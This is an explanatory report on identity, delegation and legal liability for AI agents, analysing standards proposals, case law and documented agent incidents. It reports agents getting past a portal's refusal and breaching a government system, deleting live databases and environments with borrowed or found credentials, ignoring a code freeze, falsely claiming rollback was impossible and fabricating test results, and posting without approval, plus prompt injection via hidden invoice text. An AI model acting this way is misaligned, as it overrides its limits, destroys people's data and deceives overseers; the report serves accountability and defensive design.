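This is about 90% for five steps and about 13% for 100. The 2% is invented, and real steps aren't independent, but the calculation shows how Hurst's concession and his main argument can both be right. An administrator can write a decent list for the invoice check but probably not for the certificate investigation.

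A company can respond by making the list longer. Hurst thinks many already do, granting access "just in case", which leaves the agent with permissions that an attacker can exploit through hostile text. He would rather start every session with no permissions and add what the task needs. Employees would find it tedious to request access again each morning, but software can make the request automatically. He thinks this is possible today for the predictable part of an agent's work, where a written policy can cover each request. For example, a billing agent can get access to the billing system without anyone's approval.

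A person can decide on requests that no policy anticipated. Current protocols handle this awkwardly because they expect the agent to start the approval process, but often only the service knows that an operation needs approval. Lombardo describes a newer proposal in which the service issues a signed challenge, a person approves the specific operation, and the authorisation server issues a token for that operation only. This would send the request to the right person at the right time, but it can't help her decide. She may not know why the agent wants a three-year-old wiki page, and if forty such requests arrive in a day, she may stop trying to find out.

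The company could also automate the judgement, but deciding whether an old wiki page is relevant to a certificate fault requires some understanding of the fault, which Hurst believes only another language model could supply. That would put a slow and fallible model in the path of every request, and the company would be relying on the same kind of software it is trying to control. He calls this a fundamental tension that the industry hasn't resolved.

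He may be somewhat too pessimistic, because a company doesn't have to judge every request by its purpose. Ordinary rules could let the certificate agent read any engineering document, forbid it to send anything outside the company, and require approval before it changes a setting. Those rules depend on the consequences of an action, which are easier to list than every page an agent might need. They would cover the wiki page and probably the logs, but not the personal notes, where reading is itself the harm, or a document whose text the agent could later disclose through a permitted channel. Neither side has shown how to settle this part of the dispute for open-ended work.

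Hurst also concludes that for agents "the delegation is the identity". An accounts agent that works for Maria by day and for the company at night is a good reason to keep delegation and identity separate. Its authority changes between the two jobs, but the software is the same, so an engineer who finds a fault in it has to trace everything it did under both delegations.

### The program or the running copy?

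"The same software" can mean the same program or the same running instance of it. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports on a joint session in San Francisco in November 2026, where engineers from the OAuth and WIMSE groups discussed how loosely their standards have distinguished the two. The loose distinction does little harm for much ordinary software, because copies of the same program with the same data tend to behave alike. But if one of twenty copies of the accounts agent has just read a hostile invoice, it may behave differently from the others.

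If all twenty copies share an identity, the log can't show which one changed the bank details, and cancelling the identity stops all of them. Separate identities would let an administrator stop the one copy and follow its actions. But if the fault lies in a new version of the model, she needs to find every copy that uses it, which she can't do from twenty unrelated names. An investigator may therefore need both an identifier for the copy and a record of the software it came from.

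The rule of one identifier per agent doesn't specify whether each copy counts as a separate agent. The definition by Salowey and colleagues suggests that several copies can count as one workload. *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses the common case in which a single client identifier represents a whole platform running many agents at once. This Internet-Draft would add an identifier for each instance, along with details of its platform, model and runtime environment, and include them in the tokens that services receive.

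At the July meeting, Karthik Rampalli described sub-agents that use the credentials of the agent that created them, so all their requests seem to outside services to come from the parent. Giving each sub-agent its own identity solves that problem but creates many identities. If twenty copies of an agent each create fifty sub-agents a day, one per task, the company issues 1,000 identities daily, or 365,000 a year. Most will last a few minutes, but Sheffer's review points out that an identifier has to remain traceable after the agent is gone, because an investigator may need it months later. The company therefore has to keep a record linking each identifier to the sub-agent's parent, its software and the person or organisation it acted for.

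Not everyone needs all that detail. Flanagan notes that knowing which software made a request is little help in deciding whether to allow it. The document store might need only the agent's name and its authority at 10:42, and the identity of the copy might matter only to the investigator. The difference between recording something for later use and showing it to every service along the way is important for the agent's user.

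### What an agent's identity reveals about its user

Flanagan warns that a traceable agent can expose the person it works for. Someone might use an agent because a disability makes websites hard to navigate, or to look for new work without her current clients finding out. If services can tell they are dealing with the same agent, they can combine what each knows. Advertisers already track people across websites in much the same way.

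An agent's instructions can also reveal more than a browsing history. In Flanagan's example, a person who visits several airline websites reveals only that she may want to travel. But she might have told her agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount, and gets her to a job interview without her employer knowing. The airline needs only a few booking details, but a system that passes on her full intent along with her authority could disclose all of this.

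Kasselman and colleagues want to support both traceability and privacy. They call for the stable identifiers that auditors need, but they also tell companies to put as little personal information as possible in tokens, to log a short code derived from a token instead of the token itself, and to withhold a user's identity from services that do not need it. Where privacy requires it, they prefer tokens that a service can interpret only by asking the authorisation server.

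These aims are fairly easy to reconcile inside Maria's company, because her employer already holds the records of her work and can restrict who reads them. They are harder to reconcile when the trail runs through several companies, because anyone who can assemble it for an investigation can also use it to watch the user.

One way to limit this is to prove the agent's authority without naming the user, which Flanagan says is often possible. The airline could accept confirmation that the agent may spend up to £300. The user's identity provider could also give the agent a different identifier for each service, so the airline and the recruiter couldn't match their records by the agent's identifier, although the airline would still need the passenger's name for the ticket. The provider would have a record linking the identifiers, so the user would have to trust it, and a court or investigator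 could ask for that record.

In a discussion below his post, Hurst considers a stronger method, zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An agent could use one to prove that some person had authorised it without disclosing who. He thinks the pattern of the agent's requests would still reveal some information.

Privacy also limits what can go in the purpose field that South and colleagues suggest for delegation tokens. If the field contained "find a flight for a job interview", an airline could more easily check that the agent was keeping to its task, but it would also learn about the interview.

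## Who answers for what an agent does?

Suppose hidden text in an invoice leads the accounts agent to email the paper supplier's confidential prices to a fraudster, and the supplier loses business as a result. An investigator traces the email to one copy of the agent, learns from the log that it was acting for Maria, and finds the agent's owner in the company's directory.

These records show who did what, but they don't by themselves determine who has to compensate the supplier. A court would apply negligence or contract law to the facts, and the company could not avoid liability by showing that its directory lists the agent as a "digital employee". The records would still matter as evidence because they might show, for example, that the company knew the agent could email anyone and that the agent's work never required this.

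### Three routes to liability

If a clerk had sent the email, the supplier could sue her employer. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American common law, an employer is liable for torts (civil wrongs such as negligence) that employees commit within the scope of their employment. Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* reproduces this rule. The supplier would have to show that the clerk was careless in doing her job, but not that the company was careless in hiring or supervising her.

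The law of agency offers another way to assign responsibility. An agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, the principal, under the principal's control. The principal is liable for wrongs the agent commits within the agent's actual authority. According to *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), this includes implied authority, which covers whatever the agent reasonably understands the task to require. An agent who exceeds that authority becomes liable herself.

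A company that uses a tool answers for its own carelessness in choosing, setting up or using it, and the manufacturer may be liable for a defect. Each route runs into a different difficulty when an AI agent sends the email:

| Route | What the supplier would have to show | Difficulty with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Employer and employee | An employee committed a tort while doing her job | The agent is not an employee and has no legal duty to be careful |
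| Legal principal and agent | The act was within the agent's authority, or the principal approved it afterwards | Software cannot agree to act for anyone, or pay if it exceeds its authority |
| User and tool | The company was careless in choosing, configuring or using the agent | The evidence is mostly in the company's own files |

American common law currently favours treating AI agents as tools. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, uses agency law to analyse the problems they raise but does not claim that they are legal agents. He quotes a comment to section 1.04 of the Restatement, under which a program can be neither a principal nor an agent, because programs "are instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Powell explains that this is because both parties to an agency relationship must be persons.

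The comment may not last. Kolt points out that it applies only "at present" and cites a single article, without mentioning earlier scholars who disagreed. One way to reconcile the two camps is to apply agency law more readily as software becomes more autonomous, but Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt also quotes, thinks that is when agency law stops being useful. A legal principal does not answer for acts beyond the agent's authority, and the hardest cases will involve software that does something nobody directed.

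Contract law has used the term "electronic agent" for decades, including in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that most US states have adopted. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) quotes Connecticut's rule that electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of" their actions or the resulting terms. If the accounts agent orders 500 boxes of paper from the supplier's sales agent, Maria's company can't cancel just because nobody there saw the order. The contract binds the two companies, but the agents aren't parties to it and owe nothing under it.

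### The chatbot on Air Canada's website

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada after a grandmother's death. The chatbot on the airline's website suggested that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare retroactively, but employees later said the airline did not allow this. Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability regarding misinformation* reports that Moffatt claimed $880, the difference between the regular and bereavement fares. According to Business Law Today, the airline admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out that the chatbot had also linked to the page on bereavement travel.

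The case went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims and released its decision on 14 February 2024. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal wrote that this "in effect" made the chatbot responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Many accounts say Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but the passage in Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) shows that this was the tribunal's description of the argument. The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the website, and that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on it.

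Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation. Mondaq's *It Was My Chatbot, Not Me* lists the findings this required: the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and Moffatt relied on it and lost money as a result. The tribunal also considered it unreasonable to expect visitors to check one part of a website against another. It ordered the airline to pay a total of C$812.02.

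The tribunal in the Air Canada chatbot case relied on the airline's own failure to take reasonable care, so it did not need to decide how autonomous the chatbot was. The same reasoning should apply at least as strongly to an agent that a company has deliberately given access to its email or payments. However, a small-claims decision does not bind other courts, and Air Canada apparently offered no evidence about how the chatbot worked or who had designed it. The case also involved a chatbot that only supplied information, whereas an agent can change records or spend money.

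### Blaming the software

California has since ruled out one version of this defence by statute. AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*. Under its main provision, *Civil Code section 1714.46*, defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed someone may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, the bill's author, called it "a simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), a statement from her office. The bill is fairly narrow, because it removes a defence without creating any new liability. The supplier would still have to prove its case. The company could still present evidence on causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and how much of the fault lay with others, such as the agent's vendor or the fraudster.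 The company would probably struggle to call the attack unforeseeable, now that government security agencies publish warnings about prompt injection.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) told businesses in its guidance *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (9 March 2026) that they are responsible for an AI agent "in the same way you are responsible for what an employee does", even if another company designed or supplied it. A business that breaks consumer law could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. Although the consumer law it explains is legally binding, the guidance is not, as the law firm RPC notes in *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026).

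One of the CMA's examples is a refund agent much like the one that dealt with the damaged kettle. The business should design the agent around customers' statutory rights and the shop's returns policy, and have someone with suitable experience regularly review its interactions with customers. If the agent fails to apply an extended returns period, the business should quickly correct its prompts or workflow.

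The CMA's comparison of agents to employees is about the business's responsibility, not the agent's status. A shop that registers its refund agent as a service account, with no manager or job title, is still responsible to customers for the agent's actions, as it would be for a shop assistant's.

### Using the rules without creating a person

Ayres and Balkin, who both teach at Yale Law School, see a gap in the law. Liability for some wrongs depends on the wrongdoer's intent, and AI programs don't have intentions as people do, so a company might avoid liability by using software in place of an employee. They argue that nobody should obtain "a reduced duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human agent", and they would close the gap with objective standards, which compare conduct with what a reasonable person would have done.

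The duties would fall on people and organisations. Suppose someone asks a language model to list a person's crimes and it invents several. The model's designer could be liable for failing to test it properly or filter such output, as a manufacturer is for a defective product. A user who publishes the list could be liable because a reasonable person would know that models make things up. A company that hosts a model for others would have to make it reasonably safe for ordinary use.

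The proposal leaves open whether courts should judge the agent's individual actions or the company's decision to use it. Suppose clerks carelessly send 20 of every 10,000 emails to the wrong address, and a company replaces them with an agent that misdirects five. The company would have answered for all 20 of the clerks' mistakes, however well it had trained them. If a court compares each of the agent's emails with what a reasonable clerk would have sent, the company answers for five. If the court instead considers whether the company chose and tested the agent sensibly, the company may answer for none, because it chose the safer system.

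The second result would be the reduced duty of care that Ayres and Balkin want to prevent, although their comparison with product design seems to lead to that result. They also allow for strict liability, which does not depend on carelessness, but they don't specify which agents it should cover. Judging the individual emails fits their aim better, but the standard of a reasonable clerk can be hard to apply. A clerk would never have seen white text on a white background, so the court would have to imagine what she would have done if she had seen it.

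Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, is more concerned with dividing liability among the companies involved. One company may train the model, another build the agent, and a third deploy it. Each can blame the others or the software. Applying agency law directly could make this worse. Kolt quotes Matthew Oliver's warning that companies could reduce their liability by controlling their agents less, because a legal principal's liability depends on control.

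Kolt would divide liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. A company's access to safety tests and its ability to change the agent's design would be relevant evidence. He also borrows a rule that makes a legal principal liable for negligence in selecting, training or supervising an agent. Under that rule, Maria's company could be liable for letting an agent that reads strangers' invoices send email to any address.

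Because the criterion considers resources, it could lead a court to hold the richest company liable rather than the most careless. Because it considers access to information, it could reward a vendor for not testing its product, unless the court also considers what the vendor could reasonably have found out. Kolt raises another problem, with borrowing the standard of care from agency law. If specialised agents had to meet a higher standard than general ones, large developers might stop building them and leave the work to companies with less money for safety.

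In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025), Deven Desai and Mark Riedl, a law professor and a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, argue that agents are software and that rules designed for people are a poor way to control them. They would treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid and have engineers design against each one. For example, a pizza company's ordering system could refuse an order for a thousand pizzas, whatever led the agent to place it. This is good advice on prevention, but someone still has to bear the loss when prevention fails and, as in one of their examples, an agent sells a business's product for half its value.

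None of these proposals makes the agent a legal person. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) explain why this is possible by separating legal status from attribution. Attribution here means the law's assignment of intent and responsibility, not the identification of an actor in a log. It "can operate without status", as the law firm Jones Walker summarises the idea. A court could treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose and assign it to a developer or user without giving the agent any rights.

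Shruti Rajagopalan argues that even personhood would not be enough. In an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), she observes that corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have held legal personality, but always through human officeholders whom the law could question, prosecute and replace. If an agent had legal personality but no such officeholder, the supplier could sue it but would have nobody to cross-examine.

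### Developer, organisation, owner and delegator

Naming an owner for each agent gives investigators a human to question, but it does not make the owner responsible for everything the agent does. Kolt's first criterion, the ability to prevent harm, is useful for dividing accountability for the email to the fraudster. The table is a proposal, not a statement of any country's law.

| Role | What they control | What they should answer for |
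|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model, the agent's code, testing and warnings | Weaknesses they knew about, or should have found, and did not fix or disclose |
| Deploying organisation | Whether to use the agent, and which systems it can reach | Connecting an agent that reads strangers' text to unrestricted email |
| Owner | The agent's settings and permissions, within limits set by the organisation | Leaving the email access in place after learning that the task did not need it |
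| Delegator | The task and the authority granted for it | Requesting something improper, or granting more than the task needed |

The developer may be two companies, one that trains the model and one that builds the agent around it. The supplier would probably sue the organisation that deployed the agent, because it chose to use the agent and can pay. The organisation might then recover some of the money from the vendor, depending on their contract. The owner would mostly answer to her employer.

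Maria, who delegated an invoice check to the agent, has done nothing wrong. Her name is in the log because the agent was using her authority. The insider who asked a patching agent to delete firewall logs was also behind a request, but he was accountable because his request was improper. Being named in the log as the person behind a request therefore doesn't prove fault. If an organisation treats it as proof, its staff will learn to avoid delegating under their own names.

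### Responsibility without control

Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for what can happen to someone like Maria. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human can absorb the blame, even if she had little control over what happened, and this protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

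Human approval can easily create a moral crumple zone. Suppose a manager has to approve 400 of the agent's payments in an eight-hour day, which gives her 72 seconds for each if she does nothing else. When a fraudulent payment gets through, the company can correctly say that a person approved it. But the company chose the number of payments, and she could hardly have investigated them all.

The CMA advises businesses to have a human "actively checking" an agent's decisions. That is reasonable, but someone has to give that person the time and information to do it. Kolt cites Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price on another difficulty, which is that people have to monitor systems designed to outperform them.

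Owners can be treated unfairly in the same way. If the vendor changes the accounts agent's model without notice, the agent may start following hidden instructions that it ignored the day before. The directory lists the agent's owner, but she could not have prevented the change or tested the new model before it went live.

An owner can also use lack of control as an excuse. If she could have stopped the agent and ignored three warnings about it, she deserves much of the blame. Whether it is fair to hold her accountable depends on the powers she had before the failure. She needs at least these:

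- She can stop the agent and cancel its credentials at once, without first persuading the people who benefit from its work.
- She can refuse or reduce its permissions, including those it had when she took over.
- She can see its logs, test results and incident reports, including the vendor's.
- She hears about changes to the model, instructions or tools in time to test them, and can reject or postpone them.
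- She has enough time, money and technical help for the number of agents she owns.

Some of these powers depend on the vendor contract, so the organisation has to obtain them before it appoints an owner. If it withholds a power from the owner, the responsibility that goes with that power should move to whoever holds it. For example, a finance director who overrules the owner's decision to stop the agent should answer for what the agent does afterwards.

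### The Medicare portal

A 2026 case in Australia shows who was called to answer when an agent got into a government system. OpenAI had assigned an internal agent to research public spending on medicine. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, refused the agent certain information, and the agent got in another way. Services Australia, a government agency, runs Medicare.

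In its notification, OpenAI said the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions through the public reporting page, without an account or password. The model had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out documents the government tabled in parliament, which allow a fairly exact timeline. The first four entries below use Australian Eastern Standard Time.

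| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5am | The agent enters the portal (still 18 June in the United States, the date some reports give) |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails an address for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | Services Australia's security team finds the email |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, testifies to a parliamentary committee |
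| 23 November | The minister for government services releases almost 100 pages of emails and messages |

OpenAI told the agency 83 days after the breach, and at least 29 days after recording it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said this was "way too long" and objected to the use of a public mailbox, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. His office and the country's main cybersecurity officials did not learn of the incident until nine days after OpenAI emailed the agency.

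At the October hearing, Kwon said that OpenAI had wanted more of the facts before contacting those affected. He accepted that its response "was not good enough" and that the company should have told them much sooner, even with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* also reports that he agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email.

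The committee questioned an executive of OpenAI, which had both developed and deployed the agent and so could not blame a vendor or a customer. The company's spokesperson said that its models "took actions we did not intend". That may explain the breach, but the company still had to account for it. The government also had to examine its own part. The portal was an old system, and the minister asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected site.

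Legal liability was much less clear than public accountability. In October the government was still considering whether the breach had broken Australian law. If an offence requires someone to have intended the intrusion, prosecutors may find nobody who did, which is the gap that concerns Ayres and Balkin. Agency law might not help either, since OpenAI could argue that the agent went beyond its authority. A negligence claim could focus on OpenAI's decision to connect an agent to the internet without the usual safeguards of its public models, and would not depend on the agent's intentions.

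The portal did not require a login for the route the agent used, so no identity from OpenAI's directory would have appeared in the Australian logs. The victim depended on OpenAI to discover and report what its agent had done. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs. By October it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents, and was spending more than US$500,000 a day searching its records for others. The Australian government was considering mandatory reporting of such incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome. By late November, the government was planning AI safety legislation for 2027.

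## What do incidents and surveys show about agents with borrowed identities?

The agent that entered the Medicare portal did not need a login, but an agent working inside a company usually does. It may be given one that belongs to a person or was created for another job. Four incidents between July 2025 and April 2026 are publicly documented well enough to ask whether giving the agent its own identity would have made a difference. Surveys give a rough idea of how many organisations give agents their own identities.

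### An engineer's permissions at Amazon

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, allowed its coding agent Kiro to change a live system. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to four people familiar with the matter cited in *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026). The interruption lasted 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system* reports that it affected Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending, in one of two regions in mainland China.

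Employees told the Financial Times (Rosner-Uddin) that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. Kiro therefore used an engineer's authority. Such changes normally need a second person's approval, but the engineers did not require it this time. Amazon said that Kiro requests authorisation by default, and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

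In a rebuttal published the next day, Amazon blamed user error, specifically a "misconfigured role", and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. (On AWS, a role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on.) Several employees said an earlier outage also involved one of Amazon's AI tools, but Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

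The newspaper's and Amazon's accounts of the December incident agree more than their tone suggests. Both describe an agent working with an engineer's permissions, and Amazon accepts that those permissions were too broad. A person with the same role could also have deleted the environment, but might not have chosen to. Amazon called AI's involvement a "coincidence", and since the company wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding every week, AI tools would be present at some outages by chance. But in the newspaper's account Kiro chose the deletion, and Amazon did not address in its rebuttal who or what chose it.

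### A token in an unrelated file

On 24 April 2026, the date in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, running the model Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane). The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It searched for a token, found one in a file unrelated to its task, and used it to delete a storage volume at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, in nine seconds.

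Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the customer's account, as Abdelwahab explains for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway's interface accepted the agent's request as it would have from a script. The agent therefore had all the authority that PocketOS had over its hosting, although nobody at PocketOS had meant to give it any.

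Deleting the volume also deleted its backups. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy, and Crane spent the Saturday helping rental companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while their customers arrived to collect cars. Railway had recovered the missing data by 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*.

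Crane blames Cursor for failing to enforce its advertised safeguards, and Railway for deleting live data without asking for confirmation. He also says that Railway's tokens could not be limited. Abdelwahab disputes this, saying that Railway offered tokens for an account, a workspace or a single project, and that the project token could be restricted to one environment. He concedes that Railway's process for creating a token did not make clear which one to pick.

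Crane may still be partly right. Those three tokens differ in where they work, and Abdelwahab does not mention one that can only change domains, so a token restricted to the live project might still have deleted the live database. Railway's fourth option lets a user grant more detailed permissions, but the company designed it for outside applications that act for a user, and Crane wanted a token for his own routine job.

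Crane also published the agent's explanation that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging copy. That guess would fit the events, but an agent's later account of its reasons is weak evidence.

### A live database at Replit

Replit is a platform where people build software by instructing an agent. In July 2025, its agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reports that he had also told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

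According to Fortune (2025), the agent then told Lemkin that he could not roll back the database, but he recovered the data himself. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry adds that the agent reportedly produced false test results and invented data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent "in development deleted data from the production database", which "should never be possible". He did not say which credential the agent used. His description suggests that an agent building Lemkin's software could also reach Lemkin's live data, through access the platform had given it on his behalf. Replit offered Lemkin a refund and announced that it would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve its rollback system and add a planning-only mode.

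### An answer on Meta's internal forum

In March 2026, a software engineer at Meta used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The Information, citing internal messages and an incident report, reports that the agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. The answer was wrong, and an employee who followed it changed settings, exposing company and user data to staff who weren't authorised to see it. Particle.news' *Meta Marks AI Agent Mishap as Sev 1 After Unapproved Post* reports that the exposure lasted roughly two hours and that Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

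Meta has not said which credential the agent used to post. The agent probably had either the engineer's access to the forum or its own, but neither would have let it expose the data. The employee who followed the agent's advice exposed the data, using permissions they already had.

Meta confirmed the incident and said that "no user data was mishandled". A spokesperson stressed that the agent had only posted inaccurate guidance, and that the changes people made afterwards caused the exposure. As at Amazon, the company and the press agree on most of the sequence but emphasise different steps. Meta is right that the agent did not open the data itself, but the employee who did was following the agent's bad advice.

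### Would a separate identity have helped?

Giving each agent its own identity, while leaving its permissions, the backups and the approval rules unchanged, would not have prevented any of the four harms. Kiro could have deleted the same environment under its own name if it had a copy of the engineer's permissions. The table compares this change with three others. Its entries are judgements about what would probably have happened.

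| Incident | Separate identity alone | Narrower permissions | Better recovery | Approval by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Clearer logs | Prevents the deletion | Could shorten the outage | A second engineer might refuse |
| PocketOS | Little effect, because the agent used a token it found | Prevents it, if the token can only change domains | A delay before deletion lets the owner undo it | Prevents it, if the agent cannot give the approval |
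| Replit | Little effect, because Lemkin already knew the agent did it | Prevents it, if the agent cannot reach live data | Restores the data sooner | Prevents it, if the agent cannot skip the step |
| Meta | Little effect, because the post carried an AI label | Prevents the post, if the agent can only write drafts | Cannot undo what people have seen | Prevents the post, if the engineer spots the mistake |

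Separate names for the agents would have made even tracing only somewhat easier in these incidents. Meta's spokesperson said the forum reply was labelled as AI-generated, according to Particle.news' *Meta Probes Sev 1 Security Incident After Rogue Internal AI Exposed Data*, so the employee could have known that software wrote it. Lemkin and Crane were working with the agents involved and soon knew what had happened. Separate names would matter more in a large company, where an investigator may have to work out which of several hundred engineers or agents made a change.

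The AWS case is the best argument for a separate identity. While Kiro uses an engineer's role, AWS cannot forbid Kiro to delete an environment without also forbidding the engineer. If Kiro had its own identity, AWS could restrict Kiro alone, although the protection would come from the narrower permissions rather than from the identity itself. AWS could also have narrowed the engineer's role, which it said was too broad, and this would have guarded against the engineer's mistakes as well.

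The PocketOS case is less encouraging because Cursor could have had an identity limited to the staging environment and still have found the token. Railway's interface accepted the token from anyone who sent it. A credential tied to a cryptographic key would have helped only if the agent could not reach the key either. Abdelwahab recommends a newer connection for agents, in which the user logs in through a browser and no token stays on the machine. That addresses the actual weakness, which was where PocketOS kept its credentials and how much access they gave.

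When an agent has its own identity, administrators can also switch that identity off. Doing so would have helped little in these cases, because each agent did the damage with one action or a short burst of them. Nobody can cancel a credential within nine seconds of an unexpected request. At AWS, stopping Kiro after the deletion would not have restored the environment. Cancellation is more useful against slow harm, such as an agent sending a series of small fraudulent payments over several days.

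The approval column depends on who controls the approval step. Lemkin had told his agent to show him its changes first. Crane's agent had an instruction never to run certain destructive commands unless the user asked. Both rules were text in the model's context, and neither stopped its agent. Crane therefore wants hosting companies to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, for example by text message. After the December outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, so someone other than the agent or its operator decides.

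A 48-hour delay before deletion is less ambitious, because it assumes that the mistake will happen. Railway's dashboard already had this delay, and Railway has since added it to the interface that programs use. The delay would have protected PocketOS whether an agent, a script or Crane himself made the request, and whatever name appeared in the log. It has no equivalent for Meta's data or for a payment to a fraudster, where the loss may be final within minutes.

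Published incidents are a biased sample, and the bias probably makes every preventive control look weaker than it is. If the access system had refused Kiro's request, Cost Explorer would have kept running and the newspaper would have had nothing to report. We therefore seldom hear about agents that a permission check stopped, or about the many that use a person's login and do their work without trouble. The companies' accounts are also biased, because Amazon and Replit sell the agents involved and Railway wants agents to use its platform.

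Identity controls also don't replace containment, because in July 2026 agents under test reached systems they were never authorised to use.

### How many organisations give agents their own identity?

*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026), a report by the non-profit industry body Cloud Security Alliance, found that more than two-thirds of organisations can't clearly distinguish what their agents do from what their people do. This widely reported finding comes from the alliance's online survey of 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Aembit, which sells identity and access software for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire.

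Asked how clearly their organisation can distinguish the actions of AI agents from those of humans, 32% of respondents answered "very clearly". The other 68% covers every other answer, so a respondent who can usually tell the two apart would count among those who can't. The body of Baron's report includes the word "very", but its summary omits it, as does the headline of the press release, the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026).

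In the same survey of 228 people, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's action back to its context or to whoever initiated it. The alliance could have announced that more than two-thirds of organisations can trace what their agents do, but neither headline would be quite fair. Only 25% agreed strongly about tracing, and people tend to agree with questionnaire statements. The sample is also small, and even if it were random, the 68% would have a margin of error of about six points either way.

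Baron also reports how organisations represent an agent when it performs an action. Respondents could choose more than one answer:

- an application or workload identity: 52%
- a shared or generic service account: 43%
- a dedicated identity for the agent: 36%
- a human user's identity: 31%
- unsure: 12%

The answers add up to 174%, which means many organisations use several methods at once. This makes it hard to sort companies into those with borrowed identities and those without. In a separate question about what typically determines an agent's access, only 18% of respondents said the agent's own permissions, while 23% said those of the person making the request. The two questions had different formats, but the gap between 36% and 18% suggests that some agents have their own identity but not their own permissions.

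The other much-repeated figure is 21.9%, supposedly the share of teams that treat agents as "independent, identity-bearing entities". Shadow AI Watch traces it to *State of AI Agent Security 2026*, a report by the software company Gravitee. The polling firm Opinion Matters ran an executive survey of 750 people and a technical survey of 919 for the report. Gravitee's press release *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* describes what seems to be the same executive group as 500 people in the United States and 250 in the United Kingdom, at firms with at least 250 employees. Intelligibberish's *88% of Organizations Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026) repeated the figure on 21 February 2026. Gravitee (2026) promoted its own software for managing agents when it announced the report.

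The 21.9% figure has changed meaning as others have repeated it. The Nexus Guard, in *45.6% of AI Agents Share Credentials. Only 21.9% Have Their Own Identity*, credits it to another company, AGAT Software. The title also turns a share of teams into a share of agents, although a share of teams gives a company with one agent the same weight as a company with a thousand. "Independent, identity-bearing" is a paraphrase of survey answers, not the wording of a question. Intelligibberish adds that these agents have their own credentials and permission boundaries, which is a stricter test than having a separate name. Without the original question, nobody repeating the figure can tell whether it measures separate names or separate credentials and permissions.

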